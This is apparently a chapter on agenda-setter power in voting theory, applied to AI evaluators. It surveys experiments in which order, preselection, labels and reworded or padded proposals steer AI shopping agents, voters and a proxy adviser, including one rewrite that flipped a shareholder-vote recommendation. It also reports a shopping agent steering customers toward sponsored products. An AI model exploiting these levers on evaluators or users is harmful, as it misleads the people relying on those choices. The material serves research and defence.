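A model playing Fischbacher and Schudy's game could repay a supporter or punish a chair only if the software sent it a record of earlier votes. With a full history it could do both, like the Stanford agents that bought and sold votes, and a chair could then profit from going first. Even then, the model might not return favors or refuse unfair offers. Its training and instructions may matter more than its memory, so a developer can't assume that it will show the same restraint or resentment as a student volunteer.

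The bargaining game also shows that ignoring the future can protect an evaluator. A myopic Carol would compare Alice's offer with her default of $0.40 and reject anything lower. Alice would do better to offer a myopic Bob $0.31 and keep $0.69, which is still much less than the whole dollar she could take from voters who reason perfectly. This protection depends entirely on the voters' defaults. If Bob's default were $0.05, Alice could buy his vote for $0.06.

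## One final offer against a poor fallback

In the bargaining game, the lower a myopic Bob's default was, the less Alice had to offer for his vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard model of this kind of power, in which the setter makes a single proposal and one vote decides between it and the fallback.

### The most a voter will accept

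Romer and Rosenthal describe someone like a school superintendent, who writes the district's budget and puts it to the residents for a vote. The superintendent wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief in education. The law determines what the schools can spend if the residents vote no, and the residents can't propose their own budget.

Suppose a voter's ideal budget is v, and the voter judges every budget by its distance from v. The fallback r is lower than v, so a no vote leaves the voter v − r away from the ideal. The voter will accept a budget x above v if it is no further away than that:

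x − v ≤ v − r, which gives x ≤ 2v − r.

The voter therefore accepts anything from r to 2v − r. (Romer and Rosenthal let an indifferent voter say yes. The myopic rule requires a strict improvement, so against a myopic evaluator the setter has to stop just short of 2v − r.) A setter who wants more than v gets either 2v − r or the setter's own ideal, whichever is smaller. With v = 50, the results are:

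| Fallback | Budget if the setter wants as much as possible | Budget if the setter's ideal is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the largest budget that can pass. In the first row, the voter ends up 30 above the ideal, which is as bad as the 30 below it that a no vote would have brought, so the setter takes the whole benefit of the deal. If residents could propose budgets too, someone could offer 50, and this voter would prefer it to both 20 and 80. If the fallback is at or above v, the voter rejects every increase, so the setter cannot raise spending.

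When many voters judge budgets by distance from their own ideals, a proposal above the fallback passes exactly when the median voter accepts it, so v is the median voter's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal show that the median voter isn't always decisive when preferences take other shapes. In their example, three residents vote on whether to replace an old bridge or keep it, which is the fallback. As the old bridge gets better, the decisive resident changes, and the most expensive replacement that can pass gets cheaper. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge worth building does not depend on the quality of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a replacement so expensive that all three residents would have preferred a cheaper one.

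Voters can therefore gain by giving up some control. If the superintendent may spend a moderate sum without approval, the fallback is higher and the threat behind the proposal is weaker. Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to bills then before Congress that would have required agencies to justify the budgets of federal programs from zero at least every five years. The bills were meant to eliminate waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that the requirement could strengthen agencies running programs that nobody was willing to lose.

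The same mistake is easy to make with an AI evaluator. A company might let its software contracts expire each year unless the evaluator approves a renewal. This rule looks strict, and it works well if several suppliers compete. But if the company can't function without a particular product and only the current supplier can provide it in time, the evaluator has to choose between the supplier's terms and going without the product.

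The setter in this model knows what the voter will accept. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) describes what a setter with a single offer does when it doesn't know. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the voter's ideal is either 30 or 50, so the voter accepts up to 60 or up to 100. An offer of 60 always passes, but an offer of 100 passes only if the ideal is 50. Offering 100 gives a higher expected budget only if the setter thinks an ideal of 50 is more than 60% likely. A voter with an ideal of 50 may get 60 instead of 100 because the setter is unsure. According to *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), an uncertain setter who can offer a menu sometimes does best by letting the voter pick anything on it, and the voter then gets its favorite option.

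An AI evaluator loses this protection if the setter can try out offers on a copy of it.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model in Oregon, where fallbacks varied across school districts and superintendents couldn't change them. A district could raise a certain amount without a vote, roughly a base tied to its 1916 spending plus 6% for each year since. Districts that had spent little in 1916 still had low fallbacks in the 1970s, and for many the figure was zero.

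*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analyzed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal estimated that the threat was strongest when the fallback was below about $211 per student, which they interpreted as too little to keep the schools open. The threat was credible because some districts had closed their schools for several months after voters refused a budget. Districts just below the $211 line proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those just above it. The average proposal was $957 per student.

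The 14.3% is a rough estimate, with a standard error that allows for anything from about 4% to 25%. Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback went with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the simple model predicts a lower budget. This doesn't refute the theory, because *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had already added uncertain turnout to the model, which allows the effect of the fallback to go either way. But this result does mean that the evidence for the setter's power comes mainly from the threat of closed schools, and much less from a smooth relationship like the one in the table.

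Oregon's elections weren't final offers either, because the law allowed further votes if a budget failed, up to eight in some years. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. The 1979 version of the model predicts that a setter with several chances will start high and then come down. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, only ten cut their budget by more than 2%, while 16 proposed the same budget again and three raised it. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that setters learned from the votes they lost. They suggest that a looming closure brought out more supporters, such as parents, and may have changed some opponents' minds. If so, a setter could win by waiting until the fallback seemed more real to voters.

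Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. Each district received state aid whether or not its budget passed, but Ladha and colleagues estimate that voters acted almost as if the aid didn't exist. This made a failed budget look worse than it was, and each dollar of aid led to an extra dollar of spending with no cut in local taxes. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a later study of Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, finds instead that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. Like the earlier study, it finds that these districts used low fallbacks to get more spending than voters wanted.

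Comparing districts can mislead, because a district with a low fallback may differ from its neighbors in other ways. A change in Oregon law gave a better test. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending, in dollars, if its budget failed. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

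Evidence from California suggests that setters write their offers for the voter whose support they need. When the state lowered the share of votes needed to pass school building bonds, local governments proposed larger taxes. According to *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022), the proposals received less support than before, yet approved spending doubled. The increase was concentrated in more racially diverse areas and closed their funding gap with other areas, so not all the additional spending should be counted as a loss to residents.

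The setter's power also depends on keeping other options off the ballot. In Oregon in the early 1980s, some districts could put two budgets to a vote at the same time. In *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) predict that a setter with this choice should propose only one. A second, smaller budget would let voters reject the larger one without falling back to the statutory amount.

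### Why looking ahead does not help

A far-sighted voter with an ideal of 50 and a fallback of 20 would accept a final offer of 79, because 79 is slightly closer to 50 than 20 is. The voter may know that the setter would have been happy with 60 and that half the town would have voted for 50, but rejecting the offer would still lead to 20. A myopic voter who considers only the current ballot would accept the offer too.

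In the factory case, the investor's delegate could have gained by rejecting the two-page summary because the audit came next. Here, the setter's offer is final. As *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out, the voter would have a reason to hold out if the setter could come back with a better offer.

Looking ahead can help earlier, when a vote determines the later fallback. Suppose a department has a permanent budget of 40, and the setter proposes raising it to 48 for one year, after which the budget expires. A myopic evaluator with an ideal of 50 prefers 48 to 40 and accepts. A year later the fallback is 0, and the same evaluator will approve anything up to almost 100. An evaluator that looked ahead would have kept the 40. Better reasoning at the final vote won't get the evaluator a better budget.

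### A compromise that never reached the ballot

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied final offers that AI agents both made and voted on. (This is a different Ali from the one cited for the amendment procedure.) In each game, one language model played three representatives through separate calls, and each representative had instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them, the agenda setter, chose the single final offer. All three then voted, and if the vote failed, each group received its fallback.

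These were the payoffs in one game, which required all three votes:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 (fallback) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter's group | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Second group | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third group | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Groups that gain over the fallback | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The second representative publicly asked for P1, which would have left everyone better off. The setter offered P2 instead. The second representative voted no because its group would have lost nine points under P2, and all three groups received the fallback.

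The setter's own group also lost out. P4 would have given it 57, which is 16 more than it received and six more than under P1, and the other two groups would also have gained. Neither compromise came to a vote. As Fuad Ali notes, someone reading only the ballots would see that the second representative blocked a deal, but not that it had already asked for one that everybody had reason to approve.

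The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model would have offered P4, because it gives the setter the most of any plan that all three would accept. Under majority rule, that setter would have offered P2, and the first and third representatives would have passed it. The second group would then have dropped from 42 to 33, regardless of how its representative voted.

### Majority rule and unanimity

An earlier part of the study compared the two rules directly. GPT-4.1 played 18 games under each rule, with eight plans per game. In six games, all the groups wanted the same plan. The other 12 were conflict games, in which exactly one plan was a compromise that improved on the fallback for everyone. The setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers at the same time, and the setter then made the final offer.

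Each game had two versions of the ending, called branches. In one, the setter saw only which plans the others had nominated, and in the other it also saw their messages. The conflict games therefore produced 24 final votes under each rule. Seeing the messages had no clear effect on how much the setters conceded.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group below its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Requiring a third vote would have blocked all 15 if the offers and votes had stayed the same. Across all 18 games, unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by about five points on a scale of 100.

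A veto thus protected the groups from losses but rarely got them a gain. In 22 of the 24 branches under unanimity, all three groups ended up with the fallback, although a plan that was better for all of them was available. The setters put that compromise to a vote only twice, and the other representatives didn't nominate it in any of their 24 counteroffers. The model adopted the best plan in every branch of the games without a conflict, so it could handle the format. It failed when its favorite plan couldn't win and it had to find another.

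To find out why, Fuad Ali replayed the recorded games up to the final offer and gave some setters extra help: a count of the groups that would gain from each plan, a reminder of how many votes were needed, and an instruction to assume that representatives support gains and oppose losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, setters proposed the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the extra help. Nobody voted on these offers, so the replay shows only that the help changed what the setters proposed.

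### Showing the setter who gains

The next two experiments used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and added real votes. Each had 60 new games that required a unanimous vote, with four plans arranged as in the payoff table above. The setter's favorite plan hurt one group, and two compromises helped all three groups. The representative whose group stood to lose could make one public request, which didn't bind the setter. Two copies of the setter then faced the same game and request, but only one was shown how many groups would gain from each plan.

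In the first experiment, the copy that saw the counts also received a reminder that the offer needed three votes, so either the counts or the reminder might have caused the difference. In the second, both copies received the reminder and only the counts differed.

| When a plan that helped everyone passed | First experiment, games | Second experiment, games |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the counts | 36 | 26 |
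| Only without the counts | 0 | 1 |
| Both with and without them | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 23 | 28 |

In the second experiment, showing the counts raised the number of such agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of about 42 percentage points (95% interval: 19 to 59). Every group could already work out the counts from the payoffs, so the setter received no new facts.

The voters behaved exactly as the myopic rule prescribes, so the setter's choice determined whether the results were good or bad. In the second experiment, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and on the other 83, the representative who would have lost voted no every time. The voters' task was easy because the software showed each one its group's payoff under the offer next to its fallback.

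The improvement looks less impressive next to simpler methods. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so picking one at random would have put a good plan on the ballot half the time. The setters with the counts did so in 31 of 60 games, and those without them in only six. Always putting the at-risk representative's request to a vote would have worked in all 60, because that representative always asked for a plan that helped everyone. Fuad Ali also points out that a setter could succeed by choosing any plan marked with a three, without predicting any votes. The choices fit that explanation reasonably well, since the setters with the counts offered the compromise that gave their own group less 17 times and the one that gave it more 14 times.

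All three representatives in each game ran on the same model, so the experiments can't show how a strong setter would fare against weaker voters, or a cautious one against stubborn voters. The payoffs were exact and known to everyone, and the menus had only four or eight plans. In a real negotiation, the parties may disagree about what a plan is worth, and someone has to think of the compromise before anybody can request it. The test of the counts with real votes covered one model under unanimity. Companies now have much stronger models than the two in the study.

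Further evidence suggests that AI agents have been poor at using a strong position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), language models negotiated the price of a sale in scenarios that varied each side's fallback and time pressure. Sellers with weak fallbacks still opened with extremely high prices, with GPT-4.1 models asking for $235,000. Models also tended to concede more when strong and less when weak, the reverse of what bargaining theory recommends. These negotiations had several rounds, so a model could recover from a bad opening, unlike a setter with one final offer.

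An agenda setter could use ordinary software for this step instead of relying on a language model's judgment. The software would send every plan to a copy of each voter, discard the plans that fail, and offer whichever remaining plan gives the setter the most. In the four-plan game, it would pick P4 under unanimity and P2 under majority rule.

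## How display order, preselected options and wording change AI choices

An agenda setter can change an evaluator's preferences through presentation, whereas exploiting a preference cycle, splitting a package or making an offer against a bad fallback relies on the preferences the evaluator already has. For example, an evaluator might prefer an old contract to a new one in a plain list, but prefer the new one when it is listed first, preselected or labeled "industry standard".

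*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of markets where AI agents buy and sell services, represents persuasion as a shift in the number an agent reports. Similarly, suppose a myopic evaluator scores option x at u(x) + s(x), where u(x) is what the option is worth to the person it decides for and s(x) is the shift due to presentation. If the setter can move any score by up to δ in either direction, it can raise the proposal's score by δ and lower the default's by δ, so a proposal worth almost 2δ less than the default can pass. With δ = 3, a proposal worth 45 scores 48 and beats a default worth 50, which scores 47.

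The setter can do this without a cycle or a second voter. Under the successive procedure, fixed preferences ensure that a proposal passes only if it is better than the original default. Once presentation can tilt the comparison, that protection is lost, and a single vote can leave the evaluator worse off than when it started. Under the amendment procedure, the losses can accumulate, as in the earlier example where being listed first was worth three points.

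The possible harm therefore depends on how large δ is in real models. Most experiments instead measure how often a change in presentation decides the choice between two similar options, which is easier.

### Order, ratings and labels in a web shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Their software, ABxLab, sits between an AI agent and a shopping website and edits each page before the agent reads it. The agent started with two products open in separate browser tabs and instructions to add the best one to the cart. ABxLab added no text in some trials, and in the others it placed one of ten sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!", below the title of the first or second product.

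The 50 original pairs differed somewhat in price and customer rating. Cherep and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too. The table gives results for six of the models and for a group of people. Each figure is the change in a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Favored by the added sentence | Same, with equal prices and ratings |
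|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested |

An agent looking for the best product has good reason to consider ratings and prices. The pattern in the last two columns is more worrying. A persuasive sentence shifted GPT-5's choices by 13 points when the products differed in other ways and by 53 when they didn't. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models apply simple rules in sequence, choosing by rating first, then by price if the ratings are equal, and only then by label. If so, labels would have the most influence when the options are close, which an agenda setter who writes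 the proposals can arrange.

Order also mattered more when the products were otherwise equal. In the matched trials, 13 of the 17 models were sensitive to order, and most of those favored the product they viewed second. With equal prices and ratings, GPT-4o was about 40 points less likely to choose the first product. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first, whatever the ratings, prices or labels. The shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace also favored the first proposal, though their offers arrived one at a time. A setter therefore has to find out which position the particular model favors, rather than follow a general rule such as "go first".

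The size of an advantage mattered little. Once a product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further hardly improved its chances, and even a 100% price difference had only a modest effect. If evaluators treat proposals the same way, a setter needs only a small advantage on whatever the evaluator checks first, and can make the proposal much worse in other ways.

The comparison with people does not fully support the paper's main conclusion, that agents are far more sensitive than humans. Thirty people made 50 choices each, all within the original pairs, and only the added sentence had a statistically significant effect. They used a simple two-option interface and did not browse a shop. On those pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to the added sentence than the people did. The largest effects of labels on models come from the matched pairs, which the people never saw. The models'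 much stronger reaction to ratings is better supported, though following ratings is not obviously a mistake.

### Preselected products

Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested three decision models, Jev, Decision-1 and d1, in a simulated grocery shop. In each run, a model bought one of two products in each of six categories. One version of the shop was neutral, another preselected one product in each pair, and the third labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each model made 1,200 choices per version.

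Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) developed the design for *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* by adapting an experiment on human shoppers. They ran 3,600 agents on six language models, half with reasoning switched off and half with it set to high, and collected 21,600 choices. Both studies call the preselection and the label *nudges*, the behavioral-science term for changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option.

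| Agent | Chose the product when preselected | Chose it when it had the satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 99.4% | 96% |
| Six language models, no reasoning | 92% | 96% |
| Six language models, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |

In the neutral shop, the decision models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. Each product was the target in half the runs, so even a model that always bought the same brand of pasta would have chosen the target half the time. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the models choose almost at random without a nudge, as Kaltenpoth and colleagues conclude. The increase to nearly 100% shows that preselection changed many choices, but not whether it overrode real preferences or mostly settled choices where the model had no preference. The myopic rule itself keeps the default when two options score the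 same.

Reasoning had a modest effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so preselection no longer worked on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time in both settings. An operator who turns on reasoning to protect an agent from preselected options may therefore make it more responsive to labels.

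Halimeh and colleagues explain this with *dual-process theory*, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, deliberate one. In their explanation, preselection works on the automatic mode and careful thought weakens its effect, whereas a label has to be read and weighed, so thinking can make it more effective. Kaltenpoth and colleagues extend the explanation to decision models, which write no reasoning and followed preselection more than the label. But the language models with reasoning switched off followed the label slightly more than preselection (96% against 92%), so the lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Kaltenpoth and colleagues do not compare their models directly with the earlier agents because the two studies used slightly different task texts and browser software.

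Preselection can help or hurt an agenda setter. If being the default adds k points to an option's score, a proposal must be more than k points better than the default to pass. Under the amendment procedure, that would stop a setter from lowering the score in small steps, but it would also block small improvements. The setter benefits if it chooses the starting default or designs a form with "approve" already ticked.

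### When a label is evidence

A shopper who wants good tomatoes should probably buy the kind labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The agents in the grocery shop had no other information about what their user liked. On this view, following the label 98% of the time was reasonable, and it makes sense that agents with more time to reason followed it more often. The experimenters placed the label on each product equally often, so it carried no information about quality, but the agents had no way to know that.

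The objection holds for many of these results. Among the ten sentences in ABxLab, an endorsement by Wirecutter, a product-review site, had the largest effect, and a sensible buyer might well consider it. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect, and it describes a real saving. Experiments can answer the objection by changing the words while keeping the facts the same, or by using tasks in which the right choice is known.

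Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used the first approach, and they measured the effect in money. They gave a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how much the sentence is worth to the seller. The results for headphones were:

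| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
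| 9 of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 of 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the best answer to the objection. Both sentences report the same return rate, so better information about the product can't explain why GPT-4o accepted a 22% higher price for the one with the positive wording. Llama-3.3-70B and Jev showed no preference. Changing a percentage to a fraction, or converting a rating to another scale, had no effect on GPT-4o's choices, however.

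Other results suggest that GPT-4o treats endorsements as evidence. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, but one from audio experts was worth only 1.9%. When audio experts recommended the machine, Jev chose it in none of 144 trials at equal prices. But Jev was sensitive to format. The sentence about 10,000 customers was worth 2.0% when Jev received the products as ordinary text and 10.8% as structured data.

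A high choice rate can also mislead about how strongly a sentence sways a model. When both products cost the same, GPT-4o chose the one described as having only a few left in stock 95% of the time, but a price increase of 1.6% canceled the advantage. It chose the product with the sentence about 10,000 customers every time at equal prices, and that sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 product. A conventional test at equal prices would have rated the two sentences as almost equally powerful. Similarly, the near-100% figures from the grocery shop don't show how much worse a preselected product could be before a model rejected it.

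These prices are rough estimates of δ. They depend on both the effect of a sentence and how strongly the model responds to price, so Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect its strong response to price. The experiment used only six pairs of headphones, and some figures changed by up to 8 percentage points when Buecheler and colleagues rephrased the task.

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks with known right answers. In one task, a model receives a customer-support ticket and a written rule that determines its priority. Rewording the rule changed Jev's accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, even though all the wordings were meant to be fair and the right answers stayed the same. Wordings designed to mislead lowered accuracy further. Jev's stated confidence may not alert the operator to a problem. When Sharma and colleagues removed a line that the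 rule needed, so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 89%. This experiment changed the question, which the operator of an AI evaluator would normally write, but an agenda setter can do the same when it drafts the question on a ballot.

When the best choice is known, researchers can also measure whether accepting a suggestion helps. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had older models play a game in which they chose among baskets of hidden prizes and spent points to look inside. Random choices would earn 150 points on average and perfect play about 184. In half the games, the experimenters first offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged exactly 179.54 points with this offer, which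 suggests that they accepted the default every time. They averaged 143 to 163 without it. People averaged about 175 with the offer, so the models did well by accepting it. But the experimenters had picked a good basket, and the same habit would lower the models' scores if the agenda setter picked a bad one.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a shopping agent on 40 synthetic cases, each with a known best product. When the agent asked the customer a neutral question before choosing, it picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. When it asked a question targeted to favor that product, the share rose to 70%. The change left 12 customers worse off and none better off, with all the harm in cases where the sponsored product wasn't the best. It required no false claims about the products. The test was small, and the customers were simulated.

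### Proposals put to a vote

The order and numbering of options on a ballot can change how AI voters rank them. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 vote on 24 city projects in Zurich, with 180 AI voters per experiment. They reversed either the order of the list or the projects' identification numbers, and scored how closely the new group rankings matched the old ones, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Reversing the list gave LLaMA-2 a score of −0.2, so its new ranking had little to do with the old one. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the numbers moved some of its least popular projects up.

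Neither model simply favored the projects at the top. Each AI voter gave a convincing reason for its choices, so someone reading the ballots one by one would have seen no sign that the order mattered. Because the human voters in the original Zurich experiment all saw the projects in the same order, the study can't show whether order would have affected people less. Both models are now several generations old.

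A proposer can vary wording in more ways than order. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall built an AI proxy adviser on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions based on the principles of ISS, one of the two firms that dominate advice on shareholder votes. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Hall then rewrote proposals to try to change its recommendations. Several rewrites worked on a version without the ISS principles, but the recommendations of the version with them were much harder to change.

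The adviser did change its recommendation on a proposal asking Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. It had first recommended voting against the report, as ISS had, on the grounds that the request interfered with day-to-day management. Hall then added a section, headed as an "evaluation framework", describing the subject as a priority for institutional investors and stating that major asset managers had publicly supported such ideas. The adviser then recommended voting for the report, although both versions would have required exactly the same action from the company. The added section was in plain view, unlike the hidden message Hall used on another delegate.

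Hall demonstrated this on only one proposal, and concedes that the added section would look out of place in a real one. The test also doesn't fully answer the objection about evidence, because the new section added claims instead of restating old ones. If large investors do support a report, an adviser working for other investors might reasonably take that into account. But the claim came from the proposal itself, and the party with the most to gain from a yes vote writes that text. A stronger test would reword a proposal without adding any claims, as Buecheler and colleagues did with the return rates.

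A good record on past votes doesn't rule out this weakness. *DAO-AI* (2025) presents an AI agent that votes on proposals in decentralized autonomous organizations, online groups whose members vote on how to run a shared project. The agent's votes matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. Hall's adviser agreed with ISS at a similar rate and was still swayed by one extra section. Agreement tests use proposals that people wrote, mostly for human readers, whereas a setter with a copy of the evaluator can keep rewriting a proposal until a version passes.

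Ordinary errors can make even that unnecessary. Sun and colleagues asked AI models to approve or reject 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. Of these, 48 met the standard for approval and 72 did not.

| Model | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |

The larger models approved fewer poor answers but also rejected more good ones. When Sun and colleagues required approval from both Qwen3.5 9B and a Gemma model, the number of poor answers approved fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma rejected none of the 19, but gave no usable verdict on two of them. Sun and colleagues tested the answers only as originally written, so they did not measure whether persuasive wording would raise the approval rates. The limit δ in their model is an assumption.

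Hall advises operators to write detailed instructions that focus on what a proposal would require the company to do, and to discount claims about who supports it. ABxLab offers some evidence that this could work. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of expert labels nearly disappeared. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the labels almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Because the models went from nearly ignoring the labels to almost always following them, an evaluator told to distrust endorsements may ignore true ones as well. A more precise instruction would tell the evaluator to count an endorsement only if it can confirm it through a source that the proposer doesn't control. That would address invented support, but not order, preselection or favorable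 wording of a true fact.

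## Looking ahead: what it prevents and what it does not

An instruction to ignore endorsements protects an evaluator from a proposal's wording, but not from later proposals. The natural defence against those is to look ahead and compare the final outcomes of accepting and rejecting the current proposal. In the factory case, an evaluator that did this would reject the two-page summary to get the audit.

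That works because the ballot was fixed, so a refusal was certain to bring up the audit. The cloud provider in the contract example chooses its offers freely. If the evaluator refuses the contract that scores 41, the provider can offer it again, and in the last round the evaluator will accept it because the alternative is the current contract at 40. An evaluator with foresight can see that refusing earlier only delays this result. To get the contract that scores 90, it would have to refuse an improvement in the last round, and foresight doesn't make that a better choice then.

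Committees have more to lose from a sequence of votes, and most of the theory of looking ahead concerns them.

### What a fixed agenda can still achieve

In the running example, voter 1 ranks the policies D, A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, D, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, D, A, B. The default is D, and the setter prefers A, then B, then C, then D. Myopic voters move from D to C to B to A, ending at a policy that all three like less than D.

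Suppose instead that the voters are sophisticated and the agenda is fixed. The setter then does best by proposing B first and C second. By backward induction, voters 1 and 2 pass B because rejecting it would lead to C, so the setter gets its second choice.

No fixed agenda gets the setter A. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, uses a shortcut from earlier work by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast that shows why. We list the default and then the proposals in the order they come up. Working backward from the last proposal, we keep a policy only if it beats every policy kept so far. Sophisticated voters adopt the last policy kept. For the agenda C, B, A, we keep A, drop B because it loses to A, and keep C because it beats A. D, the default, loses to C, so we drop it and the outcome is C.

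The winner always beats everything else on the list of kept policies. Only C beats D, so the setter needs C on that list to get rid of D. But C also beats A, so with C on the list, A cannot win either.

The general version of this relationship is called *covering*. Policy x covers policy y if a majority prefers x to y and every policy that beats x also beats y. Here D covers A, since D beats A and the only policy that beats D also beats A. D doesn't cover B, because C beats D but not B.

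Shepsle and Weingast (1981) concluded that the way an institution builds its agenda constrains what majorities can choose. Their 1984 article, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, gives the exact limit for the amendment procedure. With a fixed agenda and sophisticated voters, the setter can get any policy that the default does not cover, and no others. This means the setter can move the committee at most two steps along a chain of majority preferences, however many votes it schedules. The setter can therefore get B, which is two steps from D, but not A, which is three.

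This limit can be tight. When policies are amounts and voters want similar things, a setter with a fixed agenda can reach only policies near the default. McKelvey's *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986) also found that the *uncovered set*, the policies that no other policy covers, contains the likely results of two-candidate elections and bargaining in small committees. So the limit may come more from the voters' preferences than from the details of one procedure.

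If every option must appear on the agenda, however, being uncovered isn't enough to win. Banks showed that an option can then win under some order exactly when it heads a list in which a majority prefers each option to all those below it, and no option outside the list beats every option on it. The options that pass this test are now called the *Banks set*. In one of Banks's examples, with nine options, six are uncovered but only five can win. When there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can always win, so sophisticated voting still leaves the setter some influence.

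Sophisticated voting also changes which positions on the agenda are good. With myopic voters, the last position in the amendment procedure is the best, since a proposal there has to beat only the current default. Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, proves that with sophisticated voters, every amendment agenda includes an option that can win only if it is the Condorcet winner, namely the one that comes up last. If the rules bring D back for the final vote, for example, only C can join it on the list of kept policies, so C wins whatever the order of the other proposals.

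### Three rounds in real time

A fixed agenda commits the setter to holding a vote on C even after C has stopped being useful. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied real-time agenda control. The voters are still sophisticated, and they know the setter will always do whatever suits it best at that point.

With three rounds, the setter gets A. The table shows where the committee ends up from each default, depending on how many rounds remain.

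| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | B | A |
| C | B | A | A |
| B | A | A | A |
| A | A | A | A |

In the first column, no later votes remain, so the setter proposes its favorite among the policies that beat the default. It proposes C when the default is D, B when the default is C, and A when the default is B.

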